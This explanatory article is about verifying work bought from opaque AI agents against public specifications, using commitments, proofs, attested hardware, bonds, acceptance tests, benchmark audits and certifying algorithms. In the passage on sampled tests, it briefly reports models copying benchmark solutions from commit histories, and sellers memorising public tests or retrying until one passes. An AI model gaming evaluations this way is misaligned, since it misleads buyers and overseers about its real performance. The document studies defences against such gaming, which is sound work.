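# Challengeable privacy in agent economies: checking hidden agents against public specifications

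## What stays hidden, what is public and what can be challenged

Challengeable privacy is an arrangement for buying work from software agents. The agent's implementation stays hidden by default, but other parties can contest claims about its work, and an agreed procedure settles any dispute. The term has no settled definition, and related ideas go by other names. An agent here is a program, usually built around a large language model, that takes on a task, calls other software as needed, and returns a result. It is opaque when the people and programs dealing with it cannot see its weights (the numbers set during the model's training), prompts, tools or strategy.

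### A delivery plan and an objection

Suppose a grocery wholesaler has sixty orders to deliver tomorrow with four vans. It posts the job on a market where agents sell work, and attaches a specification, a public statement of what counts as an acceptable plan. Every order must arrive within the customer's time window, no van may carry more than 800 kg, and the vans together may drive at most 310 km. A table published with the job fixes all distances, driving times and unloading times. A seller's agent returns a plan, and the wholesaler puts the price into escrow, an account that holds the money until the conditions for payment are met. A rival planning firm reads the plan and objects that van 3 reaches its fourteenth stop at 11:42, after that customer's window closed at 11:30.

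The wholesaler is the buyer and the rival firm is the challenger. The arbiter, which may be a person, a committee or a program, rules on the objection. *SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a survey of infrastructure for agent markets, calls the buyer the requester and the seller the provider, and adds an evaluator who judges the delivered work. It divides a task into six stages: discovery, negotiation, execution, verification, settlement and dispute. Roles are specific to a task, so an agent that sells a plan in one task may judge somebody else's plan in another.

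The buyer, seller and challenger can all read the specification, the order list and the plan, but only the seller can see the model. The arbiter starts with the public material and receives any further evidence the parties submit. The buyer may also have secrets, such as customers' addresses, and an outside challenger cannot check any details the buyer withholds.

The seller has two ordinary commercial reasons for secrecy. First, anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without paying for it. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) calls private verifiable computation critical for competing agent services that cannot expose proprietary algorithms or data. Second, customers could game the planner. If they learn that it tends to give the latest slot to the customer with the widest time window, they will all start to state narrow windows.

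The buyer fears that bad work will go unnoticed. A plan with sixty stops can look plausible at a glance and still contain a mistake that comes to light only when a van is late. The buyer may also suspect that it paid for one model and got another. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) notes that it is not uncommon for organisations to claim to run one program while others suspect them of running a different one. The challenger may simply want a reward for finding the fault.

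### Three kinds of claim

People who argue about a hidden agent often argue about different things. Three claims need to stay apart.

- An **output claim** is the claim that this output meets the specification for this input. Here: the plan delivers these sixty orders inside their windows and within the limits on weight and distance.
- A **process claim** is the claim that this output came from a particular model or pipeline to which the seller committed itself. Here: the plan came from the model the seller advertised, and not from a cheaper one.
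- A **general claim** is a claim about how the agent behaves on all inputs, or on all inputs of some kind. Here: the agent returns an acceptable plan for every list of up to sixty orders, or it never systematically leaves one district until last.

The rival objects only to the output claim. The arbiter adds up the driving and unloading times for the fourteen stops and compares the total with 11:30. It does not need the model for this, and having it would not help.

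Proving the output claim does not prove the process claim, because a good plan could have come from a free route solver or from a dispatcher with a map. It is easier to overlook that proving the process claim does not prove the output claim either. Allen and colleagues write the process claim as an equation, Output = Program(Input), which holds even when the program performs badly. A seller can therefore prove that the advertised model produced the plan even if that plan leaves van 3 twelve minutes late. According to Sun and colleagues, proof of execution establishes that work meets the task only when the relation proved includes the agreed acceptance condition.

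General claims are even harder to establish. A thousand good plans don't show that the plan for the next list of orders will be good, and there are far too many possible lists to test them all. Refuting a general claim is easier, because a single failed plan disproves the claim that the advertised model plans well for every list, provided a process claim ties the plan to that model. Even a proven general claim would not answer the rival's objection by itself, because the plan in question might have come from something other than the agent. The general claim implies that this plan is good only when combined with a process claim.

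Buyers still rely on general claims because they must choose a seller before they have any output to check. Sun and colleagues therefore separate "capability soundness", which ties advertised performance to the agent in service, from "receipt soundness", which limits the acceptance of bad work on a single deliverable. A test score means little if the seller earned it with one configuration and serves another. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses "certification" to mean making, verifying and revoking claims about an agent, such as which tools it can access or what data it collects. Most such claims concern the agent itself, so inspecting one delivered plan will not settle them.

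### Commitments, proofs, hardware and bonds

A commitment is a short published value that fixes a secret so that its owner cannot swap it later. The seller takes the file of weights w, adds a long random number r (the salt), and runs both through a hash function H, which turns data of any length into a short string. It then publishes c = H(r, w). Nobody can feasibly find a different file that gives the same c, so the seller cannot later pass off other weights as the ones it committed to. The salt matters when the secret is easy to guess. If a seller committed to its lowest acceptable price without a salt, the buyer could hash every price from $1 to $10,000 and look for the match. *Optimistic Verifiable Claims* (Corn, Rožman and Podržaj, 2026) uses a plain hash in its protocol for bidding on secret manufacturing designs, and acknowledges this weakness where the set of possible secrets is small.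 A commitment does not show whether the model is any good or whether the seller used it for this job.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement about secret data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. Given a public statement x and a relation R, the prover shows that it knows a secret witness w for which (x, w) satisfies R. For a process claim, x consists of the commitment, the order list and the plan, while w consists of the weights and the salt. R then requires that the weights match the commitment and that the model, run with those weights on the order list, returns the plan. For an output claim, the seller could prove before payment that it holds a plan within the limits, and hand the plan over afterwards. The obstacle is the amount of computation these proofs require. Allen and colleagues cite a benchmark in which a proof for a network of about 18 million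 parameters took on the order of a minute on a high-end cloud machine, and they put the largest language models several orders of magnitude out of reach. They also warn that "ZK" in the blockchain industry often means only that a proof is short, and a short proof without the zero-knowledge property may leak information about the weights.

Trusted hardware is another way to support the same process claim. The processor isolates a program so that even the machine's operating system cannot read or alter what the program does. It then signs a statement, the attestation, that identifies the program and binds it to its output. The buyer checks the signature and compares the program's identifier with the one the seller published. Allen and colleagues report an overhead under 7% for running an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on NVIDIA's version. However, the buyer has to trust the manufacturer and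 whoever controls physical access to the machine, because current server designs do not protect against physical attacks. Attestation identifies the program that ran, but like every process claim, it gives a buyer who has never seen that program no information about how well it plans.

A bond with a challenge window usually works without any proof. The seller deposits money when it delivers the plan. For an agreed period, say two days, anyone entitled to challenge the plan may do so, usually by depositing a bond too, and the arbiter decides who forfeits. If nobody objects, the plan stands and the seller gets its deposit back. *Game of Coding* (2026) calls this pattern optimistic verification and describes it for computations that a blockchain hands to outside machines, where a result counts as correct unless a challenger disputes it. Corn and colleagues count a commitment as a challengeable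 claim only if a counterparty has the power to contest it and a limited time to do so. The weakness of this method is that a lack of challenges can mean either that the plan is good or that nobody checked it. The deposits needed to make checking worthwhile can be calculated. Unlike the other tools, a bond can back any kind of claim, provided the arbiter has some way to decide it.

### Where the idea comes from

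The economic half of the problem goes back to a 1962 essay on invention, in which Kenneth Arrow observed that buyers cannot judge the value of information without seeing it, and have no reason to pay once they have seen it. Corn and colleagues describe a "deadlock of trust" in their own field, where a workshop cannot price a job without the design file and the customer cannot show the file without giving the design away. The delivery planner avoids part of this problem because the wholesaler wants only a plan, not the model. But the plan is also information, and a seller who shows it before being paid has already given it away, so the arrangement uses escrow or a proof in advance.

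The output claim is based on Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan's 1989 work on programs that check other programs. Their checker receives an input x and a program P's answer, and it may run P on further inputs, but it doesn't inspect P's code. With high probability, it accepts if P is correct on every input and reports a fault if P's answer on x is wrong. If P is right on x but wrong on some other input, the checker may do either. Acceptance is therefore evidence that P(x) is correct, but not that P is correct on every input. Blum and Kannan intended this, because a user who needs one correct answer doesn't need the program to be correct on every other input.

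George Necula's proof-carrying code, from the late 1990s, deals with general claims. A user publishes a safety policy, for instance that foreign code must never write outside its own memory. The supplier sends the code with a formal proof that it obeys the policy whatever input it meets, and the user runs a small, simple proof checker before letting the code in. Finding the proof is much harder than checking it, and nearly every scheme for hidden agents also leaves the harder task to the supplier. But those schemes hide the code, whereas Necula's user holds it and can read it. Blum and Kannan could leave the program closed because they checked only one answer, and Necula could cover all inputs because the code was open. A seller who wants to hide the model and also prove how it behaves on every input is trying to combine Blum and Kannan's closed program with Necula's general proof.

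The closest published notion to challengeable privacy is "optimistic confidentiality", which Corn and colleagues introduced in July 2026. In their setting, the claim stands and the buyer's secret file stays private unless the other party challenges the claim. The buyer must then publish the file or forgo the contract. Challengeable privacy is broader because it also includes procedures that settle a dispute without revealing the implementation.

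### Opaque agents in current protocols

Opacity is already the default in the main standard for communication between agents, the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in April 2025. Version 1.0 froze in March 2026, and the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August, according to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026). More than 150 organisations support the protocol, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists as a primary goal that agents should cooperate "without needing access to each other's internal state, memory, or tools". The A2A Project's *key concepts* page describes the remote agent as "opaque" to its client, and IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* lists this as a benefit because it protects private data and intellectual property.

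According to Ghumare, the client instead gets a card, a task number and the states through which the task passes. The card lists the agent's skills, which are general claims the seller makes about itself, and Ghumare likens its examples to product copy. Version 1.0 adds signed cards, which help to establish whose agent it is. The agent that did the work also reports the state "completed" itself. In Ghumare's sample exchange, a client asks for a route from Mountain View to San Francisco airport that avoids tolls. The client can check the route for toll roads without knowing which model produced it, but it has to supply that check itself.

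Payment protocols do not close the gap. Sun and colleagues assessed twelve public systems and standards for agent markets and found that none fully supports receipt soundness. Seven support it under extra assumptions and five do not support it, including three protocols that authorise payment without establishing that the work meets the task. In *Agent-OSI*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a cleaner interface, in which the payment logic inspects a signed piece of evidence regardless of the mechanism that produced it. A seller could then switch from signed logs to attestation without any change on the payment side. This suits opaque agents, but the assurance a buyer gets depends on the kind of evidence, and signed logs allow a later audit without proving that the result is correct. Xu and colleagues also name disputes as a barrier to adoption, since an escrow needs time limits, rules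 on admissible evidence and an arbitrator.

Sun and colleagues tested how the rule for accepting work affects payment under ERC-8183, a draft standard for paying agents through an escrow on Ethereum. They ran the unmodified escrow on a local test network with simple document tasks. When a designated evaluator decided whether to accept the work, the escrow paid for all 12 submissions that failed the task and only 8 of the 16 that met it. Replacing the evaluator with an objective check stopped all 12 bad payments but did not get more of the good submissions paid, because the seller still depended on someone else to start the check. Once the seller could start it, the escrow paid for all 16. The researchers built these cases to provoke failures, so the results show where the escrow fails but do not estimate how often it would fail in a real market. This repair was possible because a program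 could decide whether each document met its task. The same applies to the wholesaler's vans only if the specification leaves the arbiter nothing to guess, including whether the time at the fourteenth stop is measured to the van's arrival or to the end of unloading.

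## Writing a specification that others can check

Suppose a wholesaler asks for every order to arrive within its customer's delivery window. One customer's window closes at 11:30, and van 2 gets there at 11:26 but finishes unloading at 11:34. The seller takes "arrive" to mean when the van stops, and the buyer takes it to mean when the last crate is off, both in good faith. An arbiter who has to pick one of these readings is writing the specification after delivery, when each side already knows which reading favors it.

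### From a request to a rule that runs

Drafting starts with the inputs, which must all be in published files: the orders with their weights and time windows, the table of driving times, the unloading times, the number of vans and their earliest departure. A rule that looks up live traffic gives different answers on different days, so a challenger cannot reproduce the result. The specification then defines the output format, which here is a file with one line per stop that gives the van, the order number and the position in the round.

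Then the buyer writes the acceptance rule as a program. For each van, let aᵢ be the arrival time at stop i, oᵢ and cᵢ the opening and closing of the customer's window, uᵢ the unloading time, and dᵢ the driving time to the next stop. The checker computes

aᵢ₊₁ = max(aᵢ, oᵢ) + uᵢ + dᵢ

and requires aᵢ ≤ cᵢ at every stop. The maximum means that a van which arrives early waits. The inequality settles the 11:26 delivery in the seller's favour. A wholesaler who wants the crates off the van by closing time writes max(aᵢ, oᵢ) + uᵢ ≤ cᵢ instead. Either version will do, provided that it is there before anyone bids. The program also checks that each order number appears exactly once and that the weights and distances stay within their limits, and it works in whole minutes so that nobody can argue about rounding.

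The arbiter must be able to run this program and get the same answer as everyone else. *AgentProofBench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that judge whether web agents finished their tasks, provides a usable model of the interface. The checker receives the task and the state of the system before and after the work, and returns Pass, Fail or Unknown. A crash, a malformed answer or an overrun counts as Error. Each run uses frozen source code in a fresh read-only sandbox, with one processor, 1 GB of memory, 60 seconds and at most 80 operations. The specification should include such limits. Without them, a slow machine and a fast one can give different results, and a seller can submit a file so large that the check never ends. The benchmark also requires the checker to work out at run time any requirements that depend on the starting state, so the same checker can be used for later orders.

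The next step is to fix the version of the specification. *PACT* (Sharma, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, proposes a contract format for agents in which both parties sign separate hashes of the task specification and the acceptance criteria. Each party must receive the files before signing, check them against the hashes, and keep them until the contract is final and any agreed audit period has ended. In a dispute, a file that matches the co-signed hash proves what the parties agreed. The hash should also cover the software libraries that the checker uses, because an update that changes how a library rounds numbers will change the rule. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) applies the same precaution to formal policies by having the certificate attached to an agent's action identify both the policy and the version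 of the compiler that translated it.

The specification has to name who answers the questions it leaves open. Sharma settles the most common conflict in advance: if the prose description and the acceptance test disagree, the test governs, and sellers should price their bids from the test and the sample inputs. This rule hurts a buyer whose test omits a requirement that the prose states. If the wholesaler's checker contains no limit on working hours, a plan that has a driver driving for sixteen hours passes, and the wholesaler has to pay. The rule is still the better default, because otherwise the price of a job would depend on how a future arbiter reads the description. For everything else, such as an Unknown verdict, a corrupted order list or a customer who cancels at six in the morning, the contract should name an arbiter, a deadline and an outcome that applies if the deadline passes, because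 without that outcome an Unknown verdict favours whoever is holding the money.

Sharma's format also has a field for constraints, such as a ban on certain tools. A program that reads only the delivery plan cannot check whether the seller's agent obeyed these constraints, however carefully they are written.

### Exact, statistical and judged tasks

A program can check the delivery plan exactly, because it can decide every condition for every stop. Labelling 10,000 product photographs with at most 1% wrong is a statistical task, because a person can check any one label but nobody will pay to check them all. A request for a route that is "considerate to drivers" requires judgement. Many tasks mix these three kinds, and a buyer can usually make part of a judged task exact. The buyer might turn "considerate" into a shift of at most nine hours with a half-hour break, which would leave the arbiter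 less to decide.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It reserves direct inspection for tasks that are easy to verify and not very subjective, where the buyer also has the tools and authority to inspect the result. For other tasks, it offers a trusted auditor, a cryptographic proof, or a game in which several judges must reach a consensus.

Such alternatives differ in how much they catch. Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, design a blockchain market whose contracts fix one of three verification types for each subtask before work begins. Type 1 compares hashes. Type 2 has several agents carry out the task and looks for agreement, for example between two out of three. Type 3 sends the output to a person. For a crude substitution of one output for another, Ruan and Zhang assume a detection probability near 1 under all three types. For an output in the right format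 with the wrong meaning, they assume about 0 for hashes, 0.33 to 0.67 for redundant agents and 0.70 to 0.90 for a person. These figures are inputs to a security calculation, not experimental results, but the zero is clearly right, because comparing hashes doesn't test whether a plan is good. The wholesaler therefore needs a program that computes arrival times.

Ruan and Zhang's figure for redundant agents may be too high. They suppose that each honest checker notices a subtle fault with probability 0.5, and calculate that at least one of three will notice it with probability 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. But their contract accepts an output by majority vote, so a lone checker that notices the fault is outvoted. If rejection also takes two votes, the probability of catching the fault is 3 × 0.5³ + 0.5³ = 0.5, the same as for a single checker. They do allow for checkers built on the same model tending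 to miss the same faults, and with perfect correlation their own figure also falls to 0.5. Comparing repeated work also only makes sense when a task has one right answer, and three competent planners can return three different but acceptable delivery plans.

Sharma's draft grades verification into four tiers and defines what a challenger must show in each.

| Tier | A challenge succeeds with | Claim at stake |
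|---|---|---|
| T0, re-execution | a record of a failing run | output claim |
| T1, trusted hardware | an invalid or mismatched attestation | process claim |
| T2, zero-knowledge proof | a proof that fails verification | process claim |
| T3, jury | a ruling by jurors who have staked money | whatever the rubric covers |

A buyer who moves from T0 to T1 or T2 can end up worse off. The wholesaler can contest a late van under T0, but under T1 or T2 it can do so only if the parties have put the acceptance rule inside the attested program or the proved statement. Sharma puts the practical limit for T2 at models of roughly a billion parameters. When the agent is opaque, the arbiter lacks the model and can re-run only the test, not the work, so T0 is useful only if somebody has written a test that can judge the output alone.

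### When the tests come from a sample

Publishing an exact rule does no harm, since a seller who knows the rule for delivery plans can pass only by producing a plan that meets it. Problems arise when a few test cases stand in for a wider requirement, as they do for most software and for any claim that an agent is good at a kind of task. If the cases are public, the seller can store the answers. The research firm Artificial Analysis dropped the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. But a seller who fails a secret test cannot show that the test was at fault. Running a secret rubric inside trusted hardware, as a funder might when scoring grant applications, stops anyone from altering the rubric but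 gives applicants no further grounds to challenge their scores.

The solution is for the seller to commit to the system before anyone draws the tests at random from a population that the specification describes. The committed system answers the tests, and the buyer publishes the tests, answers and verdicts so that either side can contest them. Because the tests are then public, nobody should use them again. To draw the tests, the buyer and seller can each commit to a random number and reveal it once both have committed. The two numbers together seed the selection, so neither party can control the result. A party that refuses to reveal its number forfeits.

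A system that is wrong on a fraction ε of cases passes n independent random tests with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 1% and n = 300, this is about 5%. Keeping the chance of a false pass to 5% takes about 3/ε tests, so ruling out an error rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000. These figures assume the system has no advance access to the tests. With such access, it can pass every time, even if it is wrong on all other cases.

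However, a test that requires a perfect score often rejects good systems. A system that errs once in a thousand cases fails a 300-case test 26% of the time. If the test instead uses 475 cases and allows one mistake, that system fails about 8% of the time, while a system with a 1% error rate still passes only about 5% of the time. The specification should therefore state both the sample size and the number of mistakes allowed. It should also limit retries, because a seller who can submit the 1% system to twenty fresh 300-case tests that allow no mistakes has a 63% chance of passing at least once.

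These numbers hold for cases like the ones drawn. If the population consists of ordinary weekdays, the wholesaler can infer little from them about the week before Christmas. They also apply to later work only if a process claim links both that work and the test answers to the committed system. A batch of finished outputs needs no such link. When a seller delivers 10,000 labels and the buyer then draws 300 to check, the labels themselves are the commitment, so it doesn't matter what produced them.

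### How often published tests are wrong

All of this assumes that the tests are right, and the best evidence on that comes from coding benchmarks. SWE-bench gives a model real bug reports from open-source projects and accepts a fix if it passes tests the model never sees. In 2024 OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of these problems, with three experts on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Probably few published specifications have received more care.

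OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports faults that remained despite that care. OpenAI took the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one, with a further team confirming any fault. The reviewers found material faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix need not share. One problem asked for a Python tool to read type hints, and its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`. That name was not in the problem, so a correct fix with a differently named function failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description did not specify. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, while the tests covered three.

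The 138 problems were not a random sample, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole set. It comes to about 82 problems, so the rate across all 500 is at least about 16%. The sample also favors tests that reject good work, because it was drawn from problems that a model kept failing. Tests that accept bad work would rarely have been included, since they let the model pass.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. Agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the full set). Engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). This time the reviewers did look for lax tests, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, against 4.1% for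 the agents. Only flagged tasks received the closer review, so the counts exclude any broken tasks the filter missed. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI is not a neutral auditor, because its own models take the test, but another audit reached a similar result. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an audit of the whole set that found 15 to 24% of the cases unsolvable. Its author told the maintainers and got no reply, as can happen when nobody is responsible for answering challenges to a specification.

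Mathematics benchmarks are no more reliable, even when each problem has a definite answer. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished problems that run up to research level. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records that 135 problems were corrected and 12 more were removed a month later.

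Error rates this high should worry a buyer who plans to tie payment to a test written in an afternoon. Some of the faults are easy to find. The wholesaler can run the checker on good plans from several planners, to find rules that only fit one planner's habits, and on deliberately faulty plans, to find rules that are too lax. It can also publish the checker a few days before bidding opens and pay for any plan on which the checker's verdict is clearly wrong. Once the hash is signed, fixing a mistake requires the agreement of a party who may be profiting from it.

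### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematicians who use Lean have the strictest kind of specification available. Lean is a proof assistant, a program for writing formal statements and their proofs. A small core program, the kernel, checks every inference. If the kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from Lean's axioms, assuming the kernel has no bug and the file contains no extra axioms or placeholders for missing proofs. Readers can check for extra axioms and placeholders with a command that lists what a theorem depends on.

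A formal proof can be checked without knowing who or what found it, so this method suits an opaque agent very well. In October 2026 OpenAI released a collection of mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. Readers without access to the model can still check those proofs with the Lean kernel, but manuscripts without Lean proofs need a referee. Epoch AI keeps a list of solved Erdős problems, questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. For its own attempts, it links the Lean proof and the full transcript of the model's reasoning where these are public. A seller could keep the transcript private, because only the proof is needed to settle whether the formal statement holds.

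The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what its readers think it means. Lean's whole numbers stop at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Suppose the wholesaler uses whole numbers to formalise the time window as "closing time minus arrival time is at least zero". A van that arrives at 11:42 for a window that closed at 11:30 then has a margin of zero, which meets the condition. Every possible plan would meet it, so the seller's proof would be valid even though the van is late.

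Something close to this happened in November 2025 with Erdős problem 124, which concerns writing whole numbers as sums of powers. Aristotle, a system built by the company Harmonic, produced a correct Lean proof within hours. Erdős had stated the problem in three papers, but in two of them he left out a condition that makes it hard. The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that the version without the condition follows from a known result. Lean had verified a proof of only this easier version. Here the error was in the published problem, so even a faithful translation into Lean would have reproduced it.

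A formal rule can also be too strict. Gabbay translates logical conditions into polynomials that equal zero exactly when the condition holds. The equation t = t′ becomes (t − t′)², "and" becomes a sum, and "or" becomes a product. In one worked example, each row in a table of powers must also point to the row it was derived from. A table with three correct entries (2² = 4, 2¹ = 2 and 2⁰ = 1) fails because the last row contains a pointer outside the permitted range, although nothing uses that pointer. This is the same fault as in the `get_annotation` example. Gabbay states that a certificate proves only the compiled claim, not that the policy is right or that the compiler is free of bugs.

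### CoW Protocol: public rules, private strategies

CoW Protocol, a market for trading tokens on Ethereum and other blockchains, has used this division for years. A user signs an order that states what to sell, what to buy, the worst acceptable price and an expiry time. Competing programs called solvers, which don't have to reveal their methods, then propose ways to fill the waiting orders, and the winner carries out the trades.

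The settlement contract, a program on the blockchain, enforces the conditions it can compute. It rejects a settlement that comes from a solver outside the approved list, uses an invalid signature or an expired order, sells more than the user signed for, or gives a price below the user's limit. Nobody needs to challenge a trade that breaks one of these rules, because it does not go through.

Other rules depend on information the contract does not have. A solver is supposed to give users a price at least as good as certain public exchanges offered at the time, and it must not inflate the score that decides the auction. Proving a breach requires reconstructing what was available elsewhere at that moment, so people judge these cases afterwards. CoW DAO, the body of token holders that governs the protocol, can take money from the solver's bond.

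One penalty case arose from a gap between the two sets of rules. In February 2023 an attacker drained about a week of accumulated fees from the settlement contract by exploiting a faulty helper program. A solver named Barter had given the program permission to spend the contract's tokens. The contract's checks protected users' orders, and users lost nothing, but no check covered permissions of that kind. The DAO's proposal CIP-22 called for slashing Barter's bond over the loss.

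## Checking the output itself

A buyer who can check the output doesn't need to know anything about the model, so the seller can change models every night without telling anyone. The wholesaler's checker makes one pass over the plan's sixty stops, doing a few additions and a comparison at each. The amount of computation depends on the checker and the length of what it has to read, not on the size of the model that produced the plan.

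Checking the output itself puts a buyer in the strongest possible position, but it requires a checker. Suppose the wholesaler drops the 310 km limit and asks for the shortest plan that meets every time window. A program can confirm that a plan is 292 km long and breaks no rules, but to confirm that no other plan is shorter, it would seem to have to solve the whole problem again. To avoid this, the seller usually delivers some evidence with the answer.

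### Answers that come with a witness

A certifying algorithm takes an input x and returns an output y and a witness w, extra data that makes y quick to check. The buyer runs a small checker on x, y and w. If the checker accepts, y is correct for x, no matter who produced the witness or how. The designer also has to show that every correct output has a witness, because otherwise an honest seller could return a correct output and have no way to prove it.

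Suppose some guests at a dinner have quarrelled, and the host asks whether two tables are enough to keep every quarrelling pair apart. The witness for "yes" is a seating plan, and the witness for "no" is a ring of an odd number of guests, each of whom has quarrelled with the next. Guests around the ring would have to alternate between the tables, but with an odd number, the last guest ends up at the same table as the first. The host can check either witness by hand.

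Kurt Mehlhorn, Stefan Näher and their colleagues adopted this approach in the 1990s in LEDA, a library of algorithms. One LEDA program tested whether a network could be drawn without crossing lines. It wrongly reported that one network could not, and the error came to light when someone sent them such a drawing. Later versions provide a drawing when the answer is yes, and when the answer is no, they identify a small pattern within the network that makes such a drawing impossible. Users therefore no longer have to trust the program.

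Finding a witness can be far harder than checking it. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) gives the standard definition of the problem class NP, in which finding a witness may take exponential time but checking it takes only polynomial time.

Linear programmes, which maximise a sum subject to limits that are also sums, suit a buyer especially well. Let a and b be the tonnes a factory makes of two products, which earn 3 and 2 thousand dollars a tonne. The factory can make at most 4 tonnes in all and at most 2 tonnes of the first product. The task is to

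maximise 3a + 2b, with a + b ≤ 4, a ≤ 2, a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0.

The agent returns a = 2 and b = 2, and adds two multipliers as a witness: 2 for the first limit and 1 for the second. The buyer confirms that the answer respects the limits and earns 3·2 + 2·2 = 10. Then the buyer multiplies each limit by its multiplier and adds the results:

2(a + b) + 1·a ≤ 2·4 + 1·2, which simplifies to 3a + 2b ≤ 10.

The left side is the factory's earnings, so no permitted plan earns more than 10, and this plan earns exactly 10. The buyer must also check that neither multiplier is negative, since multiplying by a negative number would reverse an inequality. Finally, each product's coefficient in the combined inequality must be at least what a tonne of it earns. Here the coefficients are 2 + 1 = 3 for the first product and 2 for the second, exactly what a tonne of each earns.

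An agent that returned (1, 3), which earns 9, could not produce matching multipliers, because every valid pair gives a bound of at least 10. An honest agent can always produce matching multipliers, because a theorem called strong duality guarantees that whenever a linear programme has a best value, some set of multipliers proves it. A solver may take hours over a programme with a million variables, but the checker only has to read the table of coefficients and do some multiplication. The multipliers reveal little about the seller's method, since they depend on the problem and any competent solver could find suitable ones.

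Multipliers that don't match a plan can still show how close it is to the best. The pair (3, 0) is valid and proves a bound of 12, so a plan earning 10 is within 2 of the best. For delivery routes, a buyer can usually expect no more than a bound of this kind. Each order has to travel in one van, so the problem isn't a linear programme, and in general no multipliers match the best plan. If the seller lets orders split into fractions, it gets a linear programme whose multipliers prove a minimum distance for every real plan. If that minimum is 281 km, a 292 km plan is at most 4% longer than the shortest. The wholesaler can therefore ask for a plan with a witness that it is within 5% of the shortest, and a program can check the witness.

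Other claims are easier to check with random tests. Suppose the seller claims that C is the product of two tables of numbers, A and B, each with n rows and n columns. Computing the product again by the schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications. In the 1970s Rūsiņš Freivalds found a faster check, in which the buyer picks a random column r of zeros and ones, computes A(Br) and Cr, and compares them. This takes about 3n² steps. If C is wrong anywhere, the two results differ with probability at least one half, so a wrong C passes twenty independent rounds with probability below one in a million. For tables with 10,000 rows, twenty rounds take about 6 billion steps instead of a trillion.

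*Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) treats proofs of this kind as a dialogue in which a verifier poses challenges and a prover responds. The challenges have to be random, because a seller who could predict them could write out all the answers in advance, making the dialogue equivalent to a written witness. *iSMC* (2026), which describes a tool that checks system designs and certifies its verdicts interactively, notes that interaction adds power only when the verifier uses randomness.

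A buyer who doesn't want to be online for the dialogue can have the seller derive the challenges from a hash of its own claim, a method known as the Fiat–Shamir heuristic. The seller can then test wrong claims in private until one passes. A one-in-a-million chance of accepting a wrong claim is tolerable when the buyer draws the challenges and sees each attempt, but it is too high when the seller can make a million attempts overnight, so these proofs need a far smaller one.

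### Training a model to convince a checker

Language models don't usually return witnesses. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes training a model to prove each answer to a fixed verifier V, a program that people write by hand and analyse in advance. V receives the input x and the answer y, may ask the model questions, and then accepts or rejects.

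V has to meet two conditions. Completeness requires an honest prover that can always convince V of the correct answer, for every x. Soundness requires that for every x, every wrong answer y and every prover whatsoever, V accepts with probability at most s, a small number fixed in advance. This holds even if the prover has read V's code and has unlimited computing power. The model itself has a separate measure, its verifiability:

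ver = Pr[V accepts the model's answer and proof],

where the inputs come from a stated distribution. A model with verifiability β is correct on at least a share β − s of those inputs.

Soundness protects the buyer on every input, including inputs nobody expected, while verifiability holds only on average. A weak model or an unusual batch of orders can therefore leave the buyer without an accepted answer, but is very unlikely to leave it with an accepted wrong one. Both guarantees depend on V running as written. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that most work on verifying model outputs either uses verification for training or assumes that whoever checks does so correctly. Correct checking is a fair assumption for a short program, but a person approving two hundred proofs in an afternoon will miss some faults.

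As with sampled tests, the buyer should limit retries. Repeating V's test with fresh randomness also lowers s quickly, so the risk is easy to fix if someone anticipates it.

Amit and colleagues give two training methods. In transcript learning, the trainer collects records of conversations in which an honest prover convinced the verifier V, and the model learns to reproduce them token by token. If an efficient honest prover already exists, the trainer can run it to generate these records. Otherwise, the trainer may be able to work backwards. For example, to produce a prime p with a certificate that lists the factors of p − 1, it can choose the factors, multiply them, add one and test whether the result is prime. This avoids a hard factoring problem. The drawback is that the model may learn quirks of how the examples were built.

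The second method is reinforcement learning from verifier feedback. The model produces an answer and a proof, the trainer runs V, and the model's weights change only if V accepts. This needs no transcripts, but a model whose proofs V always rejects learns nothing, so training starts from a model that already succeeds some of the time. Amit and colleagues also prove that transcript learning converges, under assumptions that deep networks don't generally satisfy. Their bound on the number of training samples grows with the square of the number of tokens the prover sends, which is a reason to design short proofs.

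The experiments use the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to 10,000. For 30 and 42 the answer is 6, and the proof consists of the numbers 3 and −2, because 3·30 − 2·42 = 6. The verifier confirms that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any common divisor of 30 and 42 also divides 3·30 − 2·42, so it must divide 6 and cannot be larger. The verifier asks no questions and never accepts a wrong answer, so s = 0.

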